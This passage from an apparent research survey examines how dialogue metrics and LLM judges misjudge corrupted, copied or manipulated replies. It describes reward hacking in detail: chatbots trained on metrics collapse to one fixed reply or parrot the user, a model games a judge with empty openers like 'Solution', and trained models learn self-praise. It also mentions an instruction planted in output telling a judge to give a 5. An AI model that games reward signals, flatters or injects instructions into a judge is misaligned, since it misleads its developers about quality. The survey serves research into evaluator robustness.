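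For copied turns, this defence works mainly for greetings and other set phrases. Someone checking a question usually shortens it or changes the pronouns. If a guest asks "Can I bring my dog?", the host might reply "Your dog?", but repeating the question unchanged, as the benchmark does, would make no sense.

UniEval's scores imply that repetition was the better choice in 67 of the 100 DailyDialog conversations, which is also hard to believe. GPT-4, whose scores agree much better with human ratings on this dataset, scored the copied turn as high as the human reply in only one of them. Human ratings of the copied turns would settle the question more directly.

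The verdicts are easier to defend for copied prefixes, because the reply still answers the question and the repetition can serve as confirmation. GPT-4o's 11 successes may include several reasonable verdicts, especially if some were ties. UniEval's 85 are harder to defend, since repeating the question would have to improve the reply in nearly every conversation. A copied fact can also be a good answer if the other speaker asked for it, though it may sound stiff.

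Padding has the weakest excuse. A long answer may benefit from a brief summary, but the repetitive list gives the reader every point twice.

Vasselli and Watanabe propose that either the relevance score or the content score should penalise replies that add nothing new. This would catch most copied turns, but a penalty based on shared words alone would also penalise a reply that answers "Good morning!" with "Good morning!"

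## Ungrammatical, scrambled and unpunctuated replies

Researchers have tested the effect of deleting words from a good reply, reordering words or removing the punctuation. ADEM, a learned metric from 2017, often scored the damaged replies higher than the originals. GPT judges from 2023 and 2024 almost always gave scrambled replies lower scores, but they often overlooked missing punctuation.

### ADEM's scores for damaged replies

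Sai and colleagues made ten kinds of change to the human replies in their Twitter conversations. The table shows how often the changed version scored strictly higher than the original, how closely the two sets of scores correlated and, for four of the changes, the average human rating on a scale of 1 to 5.

| Change to the reply | Score rose (%) | Correlation | Human rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Punctuation removed | 64.4 | 0.55 | 4.83 |
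| 25 very common words removed | 60.3 | 0.60 | 4.6 |
| Longer list of common words removed | 37.9 | 0.78 | 4.2 |
| Only nouns, pronouns and verbs kept | 56.7 | 0.52 | 2.78 |
| Only nouns kept | 50.6 | 0.29 | none |
| Names removed | 11.2 | 0.98 | none |
| Words replaced by synonyms | 68.0 | 0.79 | none |
| Words jumbled | 47.0 | 0.68 | none |
| Words reversed | 48.7 | 0.52 | none |
| Random words repeated | 37.6 | 0.91 | none |

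Removing punctuation raised ADEM's score in 64% of cases, although it cannot have improved many replies. It also changed the scores more than jumbling the words did, whereas human readers would react more to jumbling. The correlation with the original scores was 0.55 for unpunctuated replies and 0.68 for jumbled ones.

In one of Sai and colleagues' examples, the conversation is "do you want to watch a movie today?" and the reference reply is "will it rain tonight?" ADEM gave a reply identical to the reference only 2.22, but gave the scrambled version "? tonight rain it will" 2.7. ADEM's network processes words in order, so it could in principle have learned to penalise scrambling. But its training replies came from people and dialogue systems, and probably included few scrambled sentences with low ratings.

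### Why ADEM's scores cluster

ADEM's average score stayed between 2.69 and 2.85 for all ten changes, close to the 2.75 for the originals. Sai and colleagues found a similarly narrow range in cases where the right score is easy to guess. Replies that repeated the conversation deserved about 1 but averaged 3.03, and replies from a barely trained chatbot also deserved low scores but averaged 2.64. When the researchers swapped the two inputs, so that ADEM scored the human reply with the chatbot's reply as the reference, the average was 2.6, though the human reply still deserved a 5.

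They trace this clustering to ADEM's formula. For a given conversation and reference, everything except the reply's vector r̂ is constant, and the formula shrinks to

score = aᵀr̂ − b

where the vector a depends on the conversation and the reference, and b is a constant. The function is linear, so a reply whose vector lies between those of two other replies gets a score between theirs. If two good replies both score 4, any reply with a vector on the line between them also scores 4, even if it is nonsense.

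Sai and colleagues also argue that formulas of this type push the reply vectors into a narrow cone, as earlier research on knowledge graphs had found. They measured this with conicity, the average cosine similarity between each vector and the mean of all the vectors. It is 1 when all the vectors point in the same direction. ADEM's vectors for 200,000 Twitter replies had a conicity of 0.59.

Neither point fully explains the narrow range. A linear formula can produce any spread of scores, because a longer vector a scales up all the differences between them. A cosine of 0.59 corresponds to an angle of about 54 degrees, so the vectors can still differ a lot.

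Lowe and colleagues, who built ADEM, had already noticed that its scores stayed close to the average, and they suggested a simpler cause. ADEM was trained to minimise squared error, which penalises a prediction that is off by two points four times as heavily as one that is off by one. When a reply's rating is hard to predict, a score near the average therefore minimises the expected error. For a well-fitted model, the spread of the predictions is roughly the spread of the human ratings multiplied by the correlation between predictions and ratings. If the human ratings have a standard deviation of 1.2 and the correlation is 0.4, the predictions have a standard deviation of only about 0.48. ADEM's training also penalised large weights, which would narrow the range further.

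This seems the better explanation. If so, the nonlinear scoring model that Sai and colleagues recommend would also give scores close to the average if it were trained to minimize squared error and predicted human ratings no better than ADEM.

### Seven corruptions and five GPT judges

Vasselli and colleagues built on this work with the seven ungrammatical replies in their benchmark. The table gives the number of DailyDialog conversations, out of 100, in which the damaged reply scored at least as high as the original. All judges used direct scores.

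| Corruption | GPT-3.5 (Nov. 2023) | GPT-3.5 (Jan. 2024) | GPT-4 (Nov. 2023) | GPT-4 (Jan. 2024) | GPT-4o (May 2024) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No punctuation | 48 | 21 | 32 | 36 | 19 |
| No very common words | 16 | 7 | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| Only nouns and verbs | 10 | 5 | 6 | 6 | 4 |
| Only nouns | 23 | 6 | 4 | 5 | 7 |
| Words jumbled | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Words reversed | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Random words repeated | 9 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |

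All five judges were very sensitive to word order. Even the oldest version of GPT-3.5 scored reversed replies below the original in 98 conversations, whereas ADEM had scored the reversed version higher about half the time. Missing punctuation accounted for roughly half of each judge's failures.

Many of those failures were probably ties. With weighted scores, GPT-4o's average success rate over the seven corruptions fell from 0.05 to 0.01. Even if all the remaining successes came from missing punctuation, that would be only about 10 conversations, compared with 19 under direct scoring. A missing full stop apparently makes GPT-4o slightly less likely to give a high score, but often not by enough to change the score it writes.

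Vasselli and colleagues write that their LLM judges treated unpunctuated and punctuated replies as equivalent in 21–39% of cases. This range probably describes the weaker judges. It does not fit GPT-4o, which had 19 successes on DailyDialog, counting both wins and ties, and so cannot have tied more than 19 times. The lower limit matches the January 2024 version of GPT-3.5, and the researchers write elsewhere that judges other than GPT-4o scored the two kinds of reply similarly.

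On Topical-Chat, GPT-4o's average rate across all seven corruptions was 0.00. With 60 conversations, that is at most two successes in 420 comparisons, so even removing punctuation almost never succeeded. The human replies in Topical-Chat average 22.9 tokens, compared with 7.8 in DailyDialog. Removing punctuation from a longer reply often runs several sentences together, while a short reply may lose only its final full stop.

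### Short replies that barely change

A rule that badly damages a long reply can leave a short one almost intact. Removing the punctuation from "Thanks." gives "Thanks", which many people would write in a chat. Jumbling or reversing the word order of a one-word reply changes nothing. If a customer tells a waiter "A soda, please", keeping only the nouns gives "soda", which is abrupt but still a usable answer. A tie between the original and altered versions of such replies is weak evidence of how well the judge detects bad grammar.

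The rule that repeats words applies to each word with a probability of 0.2, so a reply of n words has a 0.8ⁿ chance of staying the same. That chance is about 17% for a reply of average length in DailyDialog and 51% for a three-word reply. Unchanged replies should tie with the original, yet GPT-4o's success rate for repeated words was only 3%. Either the program forces at least one repetition, or GPT-4o gave identical replies different scores.

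Some corruptions also disturb the punctuation. In the paper's example, removing common words leaves a space before the full stop, and reversing the words moves the full stop to the front. A judge could mark these replies down for the punctuation alone. A cleaner test would drop replies that the corruption leaves unchanged and restore normal spacing in the others.

### How much each score should fall

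The seven corruptions do not deserve the same deduction, because some destroy the meaning of a reply and others only break a convention. A reasonable set of expectations would be:

| Corruption | What the reader still gets | Naturalness | Content and relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| No punctuation | nearly always the full meaning | slightly lower | same |
| Random words repeated | the full meaning | lower | same |
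| No very common words | usually the main point | lower | same or lower |
| Words jumbled or reversed | the topic, and sometimes the message | much lower | lower |
| Only nouns and verbs | the topic and part of the message | much lower | lower |
| Only nouns | the topic | much lower | much lower |

The limited human ratings of ADEM's test replies support this order. However, removing the longer list of common words can seriously damage some replies, even though replies without those words averaged 4.2. The list, from the widely used language-processing library NLTK, includes "not", so deleting its words can turn a refusal into an acceptance.

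Vasselli and colleagues expected the corruptions to lower the naturalness score, and they did with every evaluator. Relevance and content scores also fell somewhat more often than one might expect from damage to grammar. Whether these drops are errors depends on the corruption. A reply cut down to its nouns has lost content, which is a more serious fault than its bad grammar, so its content score should fall. A missing comma rarely removes any content, so a lower content score there would be a mistake.

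The prompt's definition of grammaticality may cause part of the spill-over. It describes a reply that scores 1 as confusing and hard to comprehend, and one that scores 5 as clear and easy to understand. These descriptions concern clarity more than correctness, so they tie the grammar score to meaning and give the judge little reason to deduct a point for a missing full stop. In some of the "failures" on unpunctuated replies, the judge may therefore have followed the instructions correctly.

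The judge also has to give all the scores together, so poor grammar could affect its other scores. A developer could check this by asking for the content score in a separate prompt. The prompt could also rule out the deduction explicitly. *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), for example, tells two LLM graders not to penalise grammar, spelling, punctuation or style. After such an instruction, any deduction for a harmless slip is clearly an error.

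### A 2023 test with a threshold

An earlier experiment shows how much the result depends on which quality the judge scores. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the Effectiveness of Large Language Models* (Zhang, D'Haro and colleagues, 2023) tested seven language models on damaged replies from everyday conversations. For repetition and unnatural paraphrases, the models rated understandability. A model passed only if it scored the original more than 0.2 higher than the damaged version.

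ChatGPT, then based on GPT-3.5, did best on both the repetition and the paraphrase tests, but it passed only 13.9% of the repetition tests and 45.1% of the paraphrase tests. WizardLM, an open model, passed 0.2% of the repetition tests and 0.8% of the paraphrase tests. By contrast, the January 2024 version of GPT-3.5 scored replies with repeated words lower than the original in 96 of Vasselli and colleagues' 100 conversations.

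The two results are compatible because Vasselli and colleagues counted any drop in a combined score, while Zhang and colleagues required a minimum drop in understandability. "I I was was thinking about about getting a soda" is clumsy but easy to understand, so a small deduction for understandability may be right. The threshold may also have been harder for the open models to meet. ChatGPT and Google's PaLM 2 gave ratings from 1 to 5, while the open models' scores were probabilities between 0 and 1. Unless Zhang and colleagues rescaled the scores first, the required drop of 0.2 was a twentieth of the range for ChatGPT and PaLM 2 and a fifth of the range for the open models.

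They also shuffled the order of the turns in 200 conversations, which should lower the score for coherence. ChatGPT passed this test in 53.5% of cases and PaLM 2 in 44%, but three of the five open models never passed it. These models evidently had more trouble noticing that a conversation was out of order than the later GPT judges had noticing a jumbled sentence.

### Correct grammar with the wrong meaning

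An evaluator that concentrates on grammar can also reward a grammatically perfect sentence that has nothing to do with the task. *Reliability Crisis of Reference-free Metrics for Grammatical Error Correction* (Goto, Sakai and Watanabe, 2025) demonstrates this with metrics for programs that correct grammar. Such a metric receives a faulty sentence and its correction, and should reward a correction that removes the errors and keeps the meaning.

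One of these metrics, SOME, combines three learned scores:

score = 0.55 × grammaticality + 0.43 × fluency + 0.02 × meaning preservation

The weight on meaning is so small that a system can score well while almost ignoring what the input means. Goto and colleagues scored about 1.16 million sentences for grammaticality and fluency, then returned the best-scoring sentence, "The weather is mild.", for every input. As a correction of "You will be interesting in this job?", it scored 1.031 for grammaticality, 1.012 for fluency and 0.431 for meaning, for a weighted total of about 1.01.

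Two other metrics give more weight to meaning but measure it crudely. Scribendi awards a point when the correction is more predictable to a language model than the original and is spelled similarly enough. Goto and colleagues' program replaced one word at a time until it found a more predictable sentence. IMPARA returns a quality score if the similarity between the two sentences' vectors is above 0.9. To attack it, the program searched about 3.6 million sentences for one that was similar enough and had a high quality score. The table compares the attacks with the best of ten genuine correction systems. Scribendi's figures are totals over 4,384 sentences, and the others are averages.

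| Metric | Output for "You will be interesting in this job?" | Attack | Best genuine system |
|---|---|---|---|
| SOME | "The weather is mild." | 1.013 | 0.846 |
| Scribendi | "What will be interesting in this job?" | 4,179 | 2,200 |
| IMPARA | "I hope it will be a suitable job for me." | 0.911 | 0.763 |

SOME's ranking of 14 genuine systems correlated with the human ranking at more than 0.95. This high correlation did not reveal the problem, because genuine systems rarely replace a sentence with an unrelated remark about the weather.

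The attacks on Scribendi and IMPARA also show why a simple similarity check is weak protection. Changing "You" to "What" keeps most of the letters but changes the question, and two sentences about a job can have similar vectors but different meanings.

LLM judges were much harder to mislead in this way. GPT-4o mini, Gemma 3 and Llama 3.3 all ranked the three attacks below every genuine system. They were given the original sentence along with the correction, which apparently allowed them to detect that the meaning had changed. Goto and colleagues got high scores from them only by returning an instruction to output a 5, which has nothing to do with grammar.

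### Typing errors and layout in 2026

Replies from real users contain typing errors more often than reversed sentences. *Measuring What Matters -- or What's Convenient?* (2026) tested an LLM-based scoring system by changing, deleting or inserting characters at random. The average score hardly changed until each character had about a 30% chance of error. The effect was small at 35% and large from 40%.

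This tolerance is remarkable because, at an error rate of 30%, a five-letter word has only a 17% chance of containing no errors (0.7 to the fifth power). Ignoring spelling is an advantage if the score is meant to measure content, but many human readers would struggle with such a text.

Deng and colleagues measured accuracy instead of average scores, and found that Qwen2.5-72B graded science answers less accurately when they contained typing errors, scanning errors or filler words. Extra hyphens and unusual characters did not reduce its accuracy. A grader could become less accurate while its average score stayed the same, because errors can raise some grades and lower others.

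*When Noise Fabricates Bias* (2026) applies spelling and punctuation errors to a different task, in which a judge classifies a text as biased or unbiased. The errors leave the content words in place, so the verdict should not change, but as the title indicates, they can make a judge label an unbiased text as biased. The four judges include Qwen3-8B and Gemma-4-12B. Three of the four are small open models, and larger ones may be less affected.

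The 2026 tests of layout and paraphrase by Dev and colleagues include some of the best-known commercial judges. The exact-match rates left it unclear whether layout affected the grades for school essays. The average distance from the target grade, on a scale from 1 to 6, is more informative because it distinguishes small errors from large ones.

| What the judge received | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4o | Llama 4 Maverick |
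|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same essay, repeated | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.93 | 1.10 |
| Extra blank lines | 1.70 | 1.30 | 1.20 | 1.00 |
| Extra spaces | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Indented lines | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| Paraphrase | 1.20 | 1.20 | 0.60 | 0.80 |

Extra blank lines increased the error of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro by 0.8 to 0.9 grades compared with repeating the essay unchanged. Extra spaces increased it for none of the four judges, so these results don't support a general conclusion about formatting. With about ten essays per test, two large errors could produce a difference of 0.8.

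Dev and colleagues suggest that typing errors may affect judges' scores more than changes in meaning do. Their tests contained no typing errors, however, and *Measuring What Matters* reports that one scoring system tolerated misspelled words, which suggests the opposite for at least that system.

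## When systems are trained or selected on the scores

Replies that an evaluator overrates do little harm while they are rare. But developers also use evaluators' scores to train systems or to pick the highest-scoring of several candidate replies, and both uses make overrated replies more common.

### How a rare error spreads

Suppose a chatbot answers one message in a thousand with an empty phrase, and the evaluator always scores this phrase above a genuine answer. The developer has the chatbot write two replies to every message, keeps the one with the higher score, and trains the chatbot until it uses the phrase as often as the winning replies do. If the phrase made up a share p of the replies before this round, its share afterwards is

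1 − (1 − p)²

because a genuine answer wins only if neither reply is the phrase. Each round roughly doubles a small share. The phrase makes up 3% of replies after five rounds, 64% after ten and 98% after twelve. A developer who reads 20 replies after the fifth round has a slightly better than even chance of seeing nothing wrong.

Real training methods change a system less regularly than this, but they also make high-scoring replies more likely. The chatbot has to produce the phrase occasionally for this to happen, because an evaluator can't reward a reply it never receives.

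Errors near the top of the scale matter most, because training keeps moving the system towards replies that score highly. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Chasing the Tail*, trace the problem to evaluators that cannot reliably tell excellent replies from very good ones. A good correlation with human ratings offers little protection, partly because it covers replies of every quality and a few errors at the top hardly affect it.

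Researchers call the result reward hacking. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, write an LLM judge's score as

score = true quality + bias + noise

Reward hacking occurs when training increases the bias term while true quality stays level or falls. The developer sees only the total score, which still rises.

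### A chatbot trained on six dialogue metrics

Deriu and colleagues used reinforcement learning to find out which replies a metric favours. They started with Blenderbot, an open chatbot from 2020, and trained it with one of six reference-free metrics as the reward:

- USR-Ret, USR's relevance submetric;
- USR-MLM, its fluency submetric;
- USR-Full, which combines the two;
- MAUDE, a learned metric for conversations;
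- ATT, a metric trained to tell human replies from machine-written ones;
- BLM, which uses Blenderbot's own language model to score the reply.

In each step, the chatbot wrote a reply r to a conversation c, and the metric scored it. The training program then changed the chatbot's parameters in the direction

∇ log π(r | c) × A(c, r)

Here π(r | c) is the probability that the chatbot gives this reply, and the first factor is the direction that increases it. A, the advantage, is the reply's score minus the score that a second model predicted. Training therefore makes a reply more likely if it scored higher than predicted and less likely if it scored lower.

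The researchers repeated this for 15 epochs of 500 updates on each of three datasets: DailyDialog, Empathetic Dialogues (conversations about emotional experiences) and PersonaChat (small talk between people with assigned personalities). They ran every combination of metric and dataset ten times and kept the run with the highest score. The results therefore show how much training can inflate a metric's scores, and the effect may be smaller in a typical run.

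The chatbot almost always ended up with one of three strategies. In 13 of the 18 combinations, that strategy was to give the same response in every conversation. With MAUDE as the reward on DailyDialog, the response was "I hope it works out for you. What kind of car did you get?" MAUDE scored it 0.99 as a reply to a man who had just mentioned a business meeting.

In three combinations the chatbot learned to parrot, copying parts of the conversation and sometimes changing the pronouns. In the other two it learned a pattern, a template with gaps for words from the conversation. One speaker said a presentation had gone well and good preparation had given them confidence. The chatbot replied "i don't think i gained confidence by being so prepared", said it was sorry to hear that, and asked what the speaker meant. USR-Full gave this reply 9.07, while human replies on the same dataset averaged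 7.61.

Deriu and colleagues then scored the best strategy for each metric, along with a plain copy of the conversation. These are the averages on DailyDialog:

| Metric | Blenderbot before training | Human replies | Learned strategy | Copied conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| USR-Ret | 0.440 | 0.928 | 0.998 (parrot) | 0.998 |
| USR-MLM | 0.426 | 0.409 | 0.505 (fixed) | 0.811 |
| USR-Full | 4.951 | 7.904 | 7.091 (pattern) | 9.429 |
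| ATT | 0.0002 | 0.0006 | 0.435 (fixed) | 0.0002 |
| MAUDE | 0.664 | 0.898 | 0.985 (fixed) | 0.921 |
| BLM | 0.096 | 0.183 | 0.239 (fixed) | 0.233 |

In the paper's full results, the human scores on DailyDialog and Empathetic Dialogues are identical to those of a chatbot called BERT-Rank on five of the six metrics, which looks like a copying error. The PersonaChat results have no such duplicates, and the gaps there are just as large. The fixed response scored 0.852 on USR-MLM, compared with 0.267 for human replies, and 0.813 on ATT, compared with 0.0024.

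A good correlation with human ratings did not prevent this. USR-Ret had the highest correlation of the six metrics on PersonaChat, at 0.605, but a single sentence about loving music brought its score to 0.977 on that dataset, above the 0.927 for human replies.

### Metrics that seemed to resist

ATT was the only metric that consistently gave copied conversations low scores, but this doesn't show that it can recognise a good reply. It gave low scores to nearly everything, including human replies on DailyDialog, which averaged 0.0006. Its correlation with human ratings was 0.154 on DailyDialog and slightly negative on PersonaChat. The reply that finally got a high score on DailyDialog was a jumble of exclamation marks, asterisks and the word "freaking".

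The trained chatbot's own replies scored above the human average in 17 of the 18 combinations. The exception was USR-Full on DailyDialog, where they averaged 7.65. USR-Full looks more robust when judged by the learned pattern, a template that the researchers extracted by hand and filled in themselves, because the template scored below human replies on both datasets where it appeared. But on Empathetic Dialogues, the chatbot's own replies averaged 8.67, well above the human score. Similarly, MAUDE scored the extracted sentence below human replies only on PersonaChat (0.933 against 0.951), and there the chatbot, which used that sentence about 70% of the time, averaged 0.98.

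Copying the conversation also scored clearly higher than the learned strategy on USR-Full with all three datasets, and on USR-MLM with DailyDialog, so in these cases training had failed to find a simpler and more effective trick. Deriu and colleagues describe one run in which the share of identical replies rose from 0 to 0.94 while the average reward rose from 0.78 to 0.92. A chatbot that sends almost the same reply every time has little chance of discovering a better one. If reinforcement learning fails to find a way to exploit a metric, that is therefore weak evidence that the metric is safe.

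Nobody rated the learned replies, but a few of them would be acceptable in a single exchange. With BLM as the reward on PersonaChat, the chatbot made a friendly remark and asked about hobbies, which is reasonable when two strangers meet. The reply becomes absurd only when the chatbot sends it after every message. Even an accurate metric cannot detect this repetition if it scores one reply at a time.

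### The run that collapsed into "Solution"

An LLM judge with access to the correct answer can cause the same kind of failure. The study of master keys in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* began with a training run in which Qwen2.5-72B compared a model's answers with reference answers. The model received a reward of 1 for each YES from the judge and 0 for each NO. Its replies shrank to fewer than 30 tokens, and the judge kept accepting them even once the model was writing only openers such as "Solution" or "Let's solve this problem step by step."

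An empty opener earns a model more reward than genuine attempts once the judge accepts it more often. If the model solves 40% of the problems and the judge accepts "Solution" for 60%, always replying "Solution" raises the average reward by half. This is more likely with hard problems and weak models, since genuine attempts earn less. In the researchers' later tests, Qwen2.5-72B accepted about two thirds of the master keys, so few models would have earned more by solving difficult problems.

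The average reward rises during such a collapse, so it cannot reveal the problem. In the failed run, the collapse was visible in the length of the replies, which shrank, and in the KL divergence, which surged at the same time. KL divergence measures how far a model's word probabilities have moved from those it started with. A comparable run that did not collapse showed neither change. One failed run does not show how often this happens, but both measurements are easy to record.

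### Praise for the user and for the reply

Open-ended tasks have no reference answer, so developers often give the judge a rubric, a list of criteria that a good reply should meet. A model trained on the resulting scores may learn to flatter the user or praise its own reply.

The Chinese company Moonshot AI took precautions against both habits. According to the *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025), its model K2 wrote several replies to each prompt and compared them in pairs using a set of rubrics. To prevent reward hacking, two of the rules said that a reply must not begin by complimenting the user or the question, as in "Good question!", and must not explain why it is good or how well it has met the request. Another criterion covered flattery anywhere in the reply. For tasks with explicit instructions, Moonshot added a check for replies that falsely claim to have followed them.

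These rules also discouraged phrases such as "I might be wrong", and the rubrics favoured direct and decisive answers, so K2 may sound more certain than it should. The report explains the rules' purpose, but it does not document a run in which K2 showed either habit or measure how well the rules worked. The rules are evidence that the developers took the problem seriously, but they do not show how common it was.

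Wang and colleagues list several other projects whose developers did report self-praise or a flattering tone. In such projects it is hard to prove that a judge's bias caused the habit, because the judge may have many biases and nobody knows the true quality of the replies. They therefore built a judge with a known bias. One copy of Qwen3.5-27B scored each reply against the rubric, and a second copy checked whether the reply praised itself. The reward was

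reward = rubric score + 0.5 × bonus

where the bonus was 1 for a reply with self-praise and 0 otherwise. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on these rewards, once with instructions to follow (the VerInstruct dataset) and once with health questions (HealthBench). It learned to praise itself in both cases. The table compares the resulting models on a test of the skill they were trained in and on Arena-Hard, a general benchmark with an LLM judge.

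| Qwen3-4B | Instruction test | Arena-Hard | HealthBench | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 31.7 | 10.3 | 42.8 | 10.3 |
| Trained without the bonus | 33.3 | 8.5 | 47.4 | 10.6 |
| Trained with the self-praise bonus | 23.7 | 10.5 | 36.1 | 8.5 |

The first two columns of scores are for the models trained on VerInstruct, and the last two are for those trained on HealthBench. In both cases, the model that learned self-praise did worse at its own task after training than before. But on Arena-Hard, the self-praising model trained on VerInstruct scored higher than the one trained without the bonus. Wang and colleagues suspect that its new habits also raised its score from the benchmark's judge. If so, checking a trained model with a second LLM judge can miss the decline.

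On VerInstruct, self-praise became established only around step 478, whereas the use of certain rewarded words was established by step 116. Wang and colleagues relate this difference to an odds ratio from the first 60 steps, before any hacking. It divides the odds of the rewarded habit among successful replies by its odds among unsuccessful ones. The ratio was 1.09 for the words, so they were slightly more common in successful replies, and training on quality alone would have encouraged them. For self-praise it was 0.53, so training for quality initially discouraged it. No hacking appeared in two of the eight settings, a bonus for blessings on VerInstruct and one for a particular format on HealthBench. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the model rarely writing such replies in the first place.

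The experiment shows how a model responds to a biased judge, but not how strong the bias is in ordinary judges. The bonus was large, apparently worth half the range of the rubric score. Plain self-praise also won almost no comparisons in the null-model tests on GPT-4. A natural bias would probably be smaller and take effect more slowly, though a model could still learn to exploit it over a long training run.

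Rubrics can also let a model gain points by adding material, whether or not the reply improves. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that 90.2% of the weight in the rubrics it analysed is on criteria that reward a reply for containing something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a certain style. Only 8.6% is on criteria that depend on the absence of faults. After training, scores on the first kind of criterion had risen sharply, while scores on the second were flat or lower.

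*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* checks the trained model's replies with three leading judge models from different companies. If these judges reject a point that the training judge awarded, a better judge would help. But some replies meet the rubric's criteria and are still worse overall, and fixing that requires a better rubric.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (September 2026) proposes a rubric that groups the criteria and ends each group with a failure clause, which applies if, for example, the reply delays urgent care. When the clause applies, the whole group scores zero. According to the paper, this is stricter than deducting a point because a model can make up for a deduction by adding more content. Points from other groups can still compensate for the loss.

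The second proposal, *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026), adds rules during training. A language model looks for bad habits in the highest-scoring replies, and each habit becomes a penalty for later replies. The instructions require that a judge can recognise the habit from one reply and its conversation. This would work for self-praise, but not for the fixed responses that Deriu and colleagues found, because those often look normal until one sees them repeated.

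### Picking the highest-scoring reply

A developer can also use the scores without training, by generating several candidate replies and sending the one that scores highest, which is called reranking. The winning system in the BEA 2023 competition used DialogRPT to rerank its candidates.

In *NAISTeacher*, Vasselli, Vasselli and colleagues (2023) prompted GPT-3.5 in several ways to write the teacher's next turn. Judging by the prompts, this gave them a dozen or more candidates per conversation. They filtered out unsuitable ones and submitted the candidate with the highest DialogRPT composite. They also used the scores to improve one of the prompts, adding the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring replies from a first set as a good and a bad example. This raised the average composite, multiplied by 100, from 36.5 to 40.9. The real teachers' replies averaged 32.8.

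The reranker tended to favor replies that gave the answer away. In one lesson, the teacher had asked the student to complete a sentence that began "Australia used". The reranker chose a reply that contained the finished sentence (score 68.17) over one that reminded the student about the verb form and asked for another attempt (50.34). A language teacher would probably prefer the second reply, but DialogRPT was trained on Reddit, where people usually want a complete answer.

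Length alone does not explain the preference. Asking GPT-3.5 for three to five sentences lengthened its replies from about 30 words to 41 with one prompt and from 26 to 42 with another, but the average composite score fell slightly in both cases. So although DialogRPT's scores correlate with length on ordinary dialogue data, a reranker will not necessarily pick the longest candidate.

Human raters still ranked the system's replies ahead of those of the other two finalists and the real teachers on all three questions. Its average rank for helpfulness was 1.87 (1 is best, 4 is worst), compared with 3.09 for the teachers. DialogRPT could only choose among replies that GPT-3.5 had written for this purpose, so even a poor choice was usually decent.

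GPT-3.5 sometimes put "Teacher:" in front of a reply, and the team's program also removed this tag before scoring. Because DialogRPT gives higher scores to replies with such tags, the reranker would otherwise probably have ranked the tagged candidates higher. A tag that appeared in only a few candidates could then have become common in the submitted replies.

The team also overruled the scores when they looked wrong. The prompt with the two examples scored highest when the student had spoken last. But when the teacher had spoken last and was to continue, replies generated with this prompt often sounded as if the student had spoken in between, so the team dropped it for those conversations despite its good scores.

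### Choosing between systems

Developers make similar choices between versions of a system. Mehri and colleagues point out that human evaluation is too expensive for the many small decisions during development, such as which settings to use or which version to keep. With an automatic metric, a developer may make hundreds of these decisions. Each one slightly favours whatever the metric overrates, although no single choice looks suspicious.

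Leaderboards extend this to a whole research community. Researchers are slow to adopt a new metric because they cannot compare its scores with earlier work, but competitions speed adoption. The ninth Dialogue System Technology Challenge, for example, used USR. Deriu and colleagues later showed that USR's combined score rates a copied conversation above a human reply. Entrants in a public competition also know exactly which score to aim for. The "teacher:" tag moved one entry up three places, and the results with null models show how much a deliberate attack can raise a score.

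Metrics go through the same process. Yeh and colleagues compared metrics and found that many did disproportionately well on the datasets their developers had used. Mehri and colleagues take this as a sign that researchers had unintentionally optimised for those datasets.

### How much pressure each use applies

As a rough comparison, if a chatbot writes the empty phrase from the first example once in a thousand replies and that phrase always scores highest, a reranker choosing among n candidates sends it with probability 1 − 0.999ⁿ.

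| Use of the score | Share of replies with the phrase |
|---|---|
| No selection | 0.1% |
| Best of 12 candidates | 1.2% |
| Best of 100 candidates | 9.5% |
| Best of 1,024 candidates | 64% |
| 10 rounds of training on the better of two | 64% |
| 12 rounds of training on the better of two | 98% |

Reranking n candidates can make an error at most n times as common, which is usually tolerable for a dozen candidates. Training compounds the effect, so ten rounds with two candidates each have the same effect as choosing once from 1,024. Deriu and colleagues' chatbot went through 7,500 updates. Each update was a much smaller step than a round in the table, but in some runs the chatbot ended up giving the same reply in 99% or more of conversations.

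However, selection can have a large effect even without training. The search that misled ADEM had 470,000 tweets to choose from, so some irrelevant reply nearly always scored well. Leaderboards are difficult to place in the table because people do the optimising. Even with few entries, each entrant can study the metric, guess what it rewards and write a reply to match, as the designers of the null models did.

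The table also assumes that the phrase always wins and that nothing else changes. Nobody appears to have tested how well the comparison holds by using reranking and reinforcement learning on the same chatbot with the same dialogue metric. Whatever the numbers, a developer who discovers a fault in a reranker can replace the evaluator and get better replies the same day. After training, the habit is part of the model, and removing it takes further training or a return to an earlier version.

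## What a test result shows and does not show

Developers usually choose an evaluator because its scores agree well with human ratings, but this agreement is a poor guide to how it will score manipulated replies. An evaluator that does badly on manipulated replies may still be useful, depending largely on how many odd replies it will have to score.

### Agreement and robustness side by side

Vasselli and colleagues measured both properties on the same conversations. The table shows Kendall's tau with overall human ratings (higher is better) and the attack success rate averaged over the four manipulation categories (lower is better).

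| Evaluator | DailyDialog: tau | DailyDialog: success rate | Topical-Chat: tau | Topical-Chat: success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniEval | 0.349 | 0.23 | 0.487 | 0.01 |
| Llama 2, direct | 0.418 | 0.23 | 0.445 | 0.10 |
| Mixtral, direct | 0.514 | 0.23 | 0.440 | 0.06 |
| GPT-3.5 (January 2024), direct | 0.508 | 0.17 | 0.473 | 0.14 |
| GPT-4o, direct | 0.562 | 0.10 | 0.616 | 0.01 |
| GPT-4o, weighted | 0.526 | 0.03 | 0.590 | 0.01 |

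GPT-4o does best on both success rate and agreement with human ratings, so the two measures are somewhat related. But on DailyDialog, UniEval, Llama 2 and Mixtral have the same success rate, although their taus with human ratings range from 0.349 to 0.514. On Topical-Chat, UniEval and GPT-3.5 agree with human ratings about equally well, but their success rates are 0.01 and 0.14.

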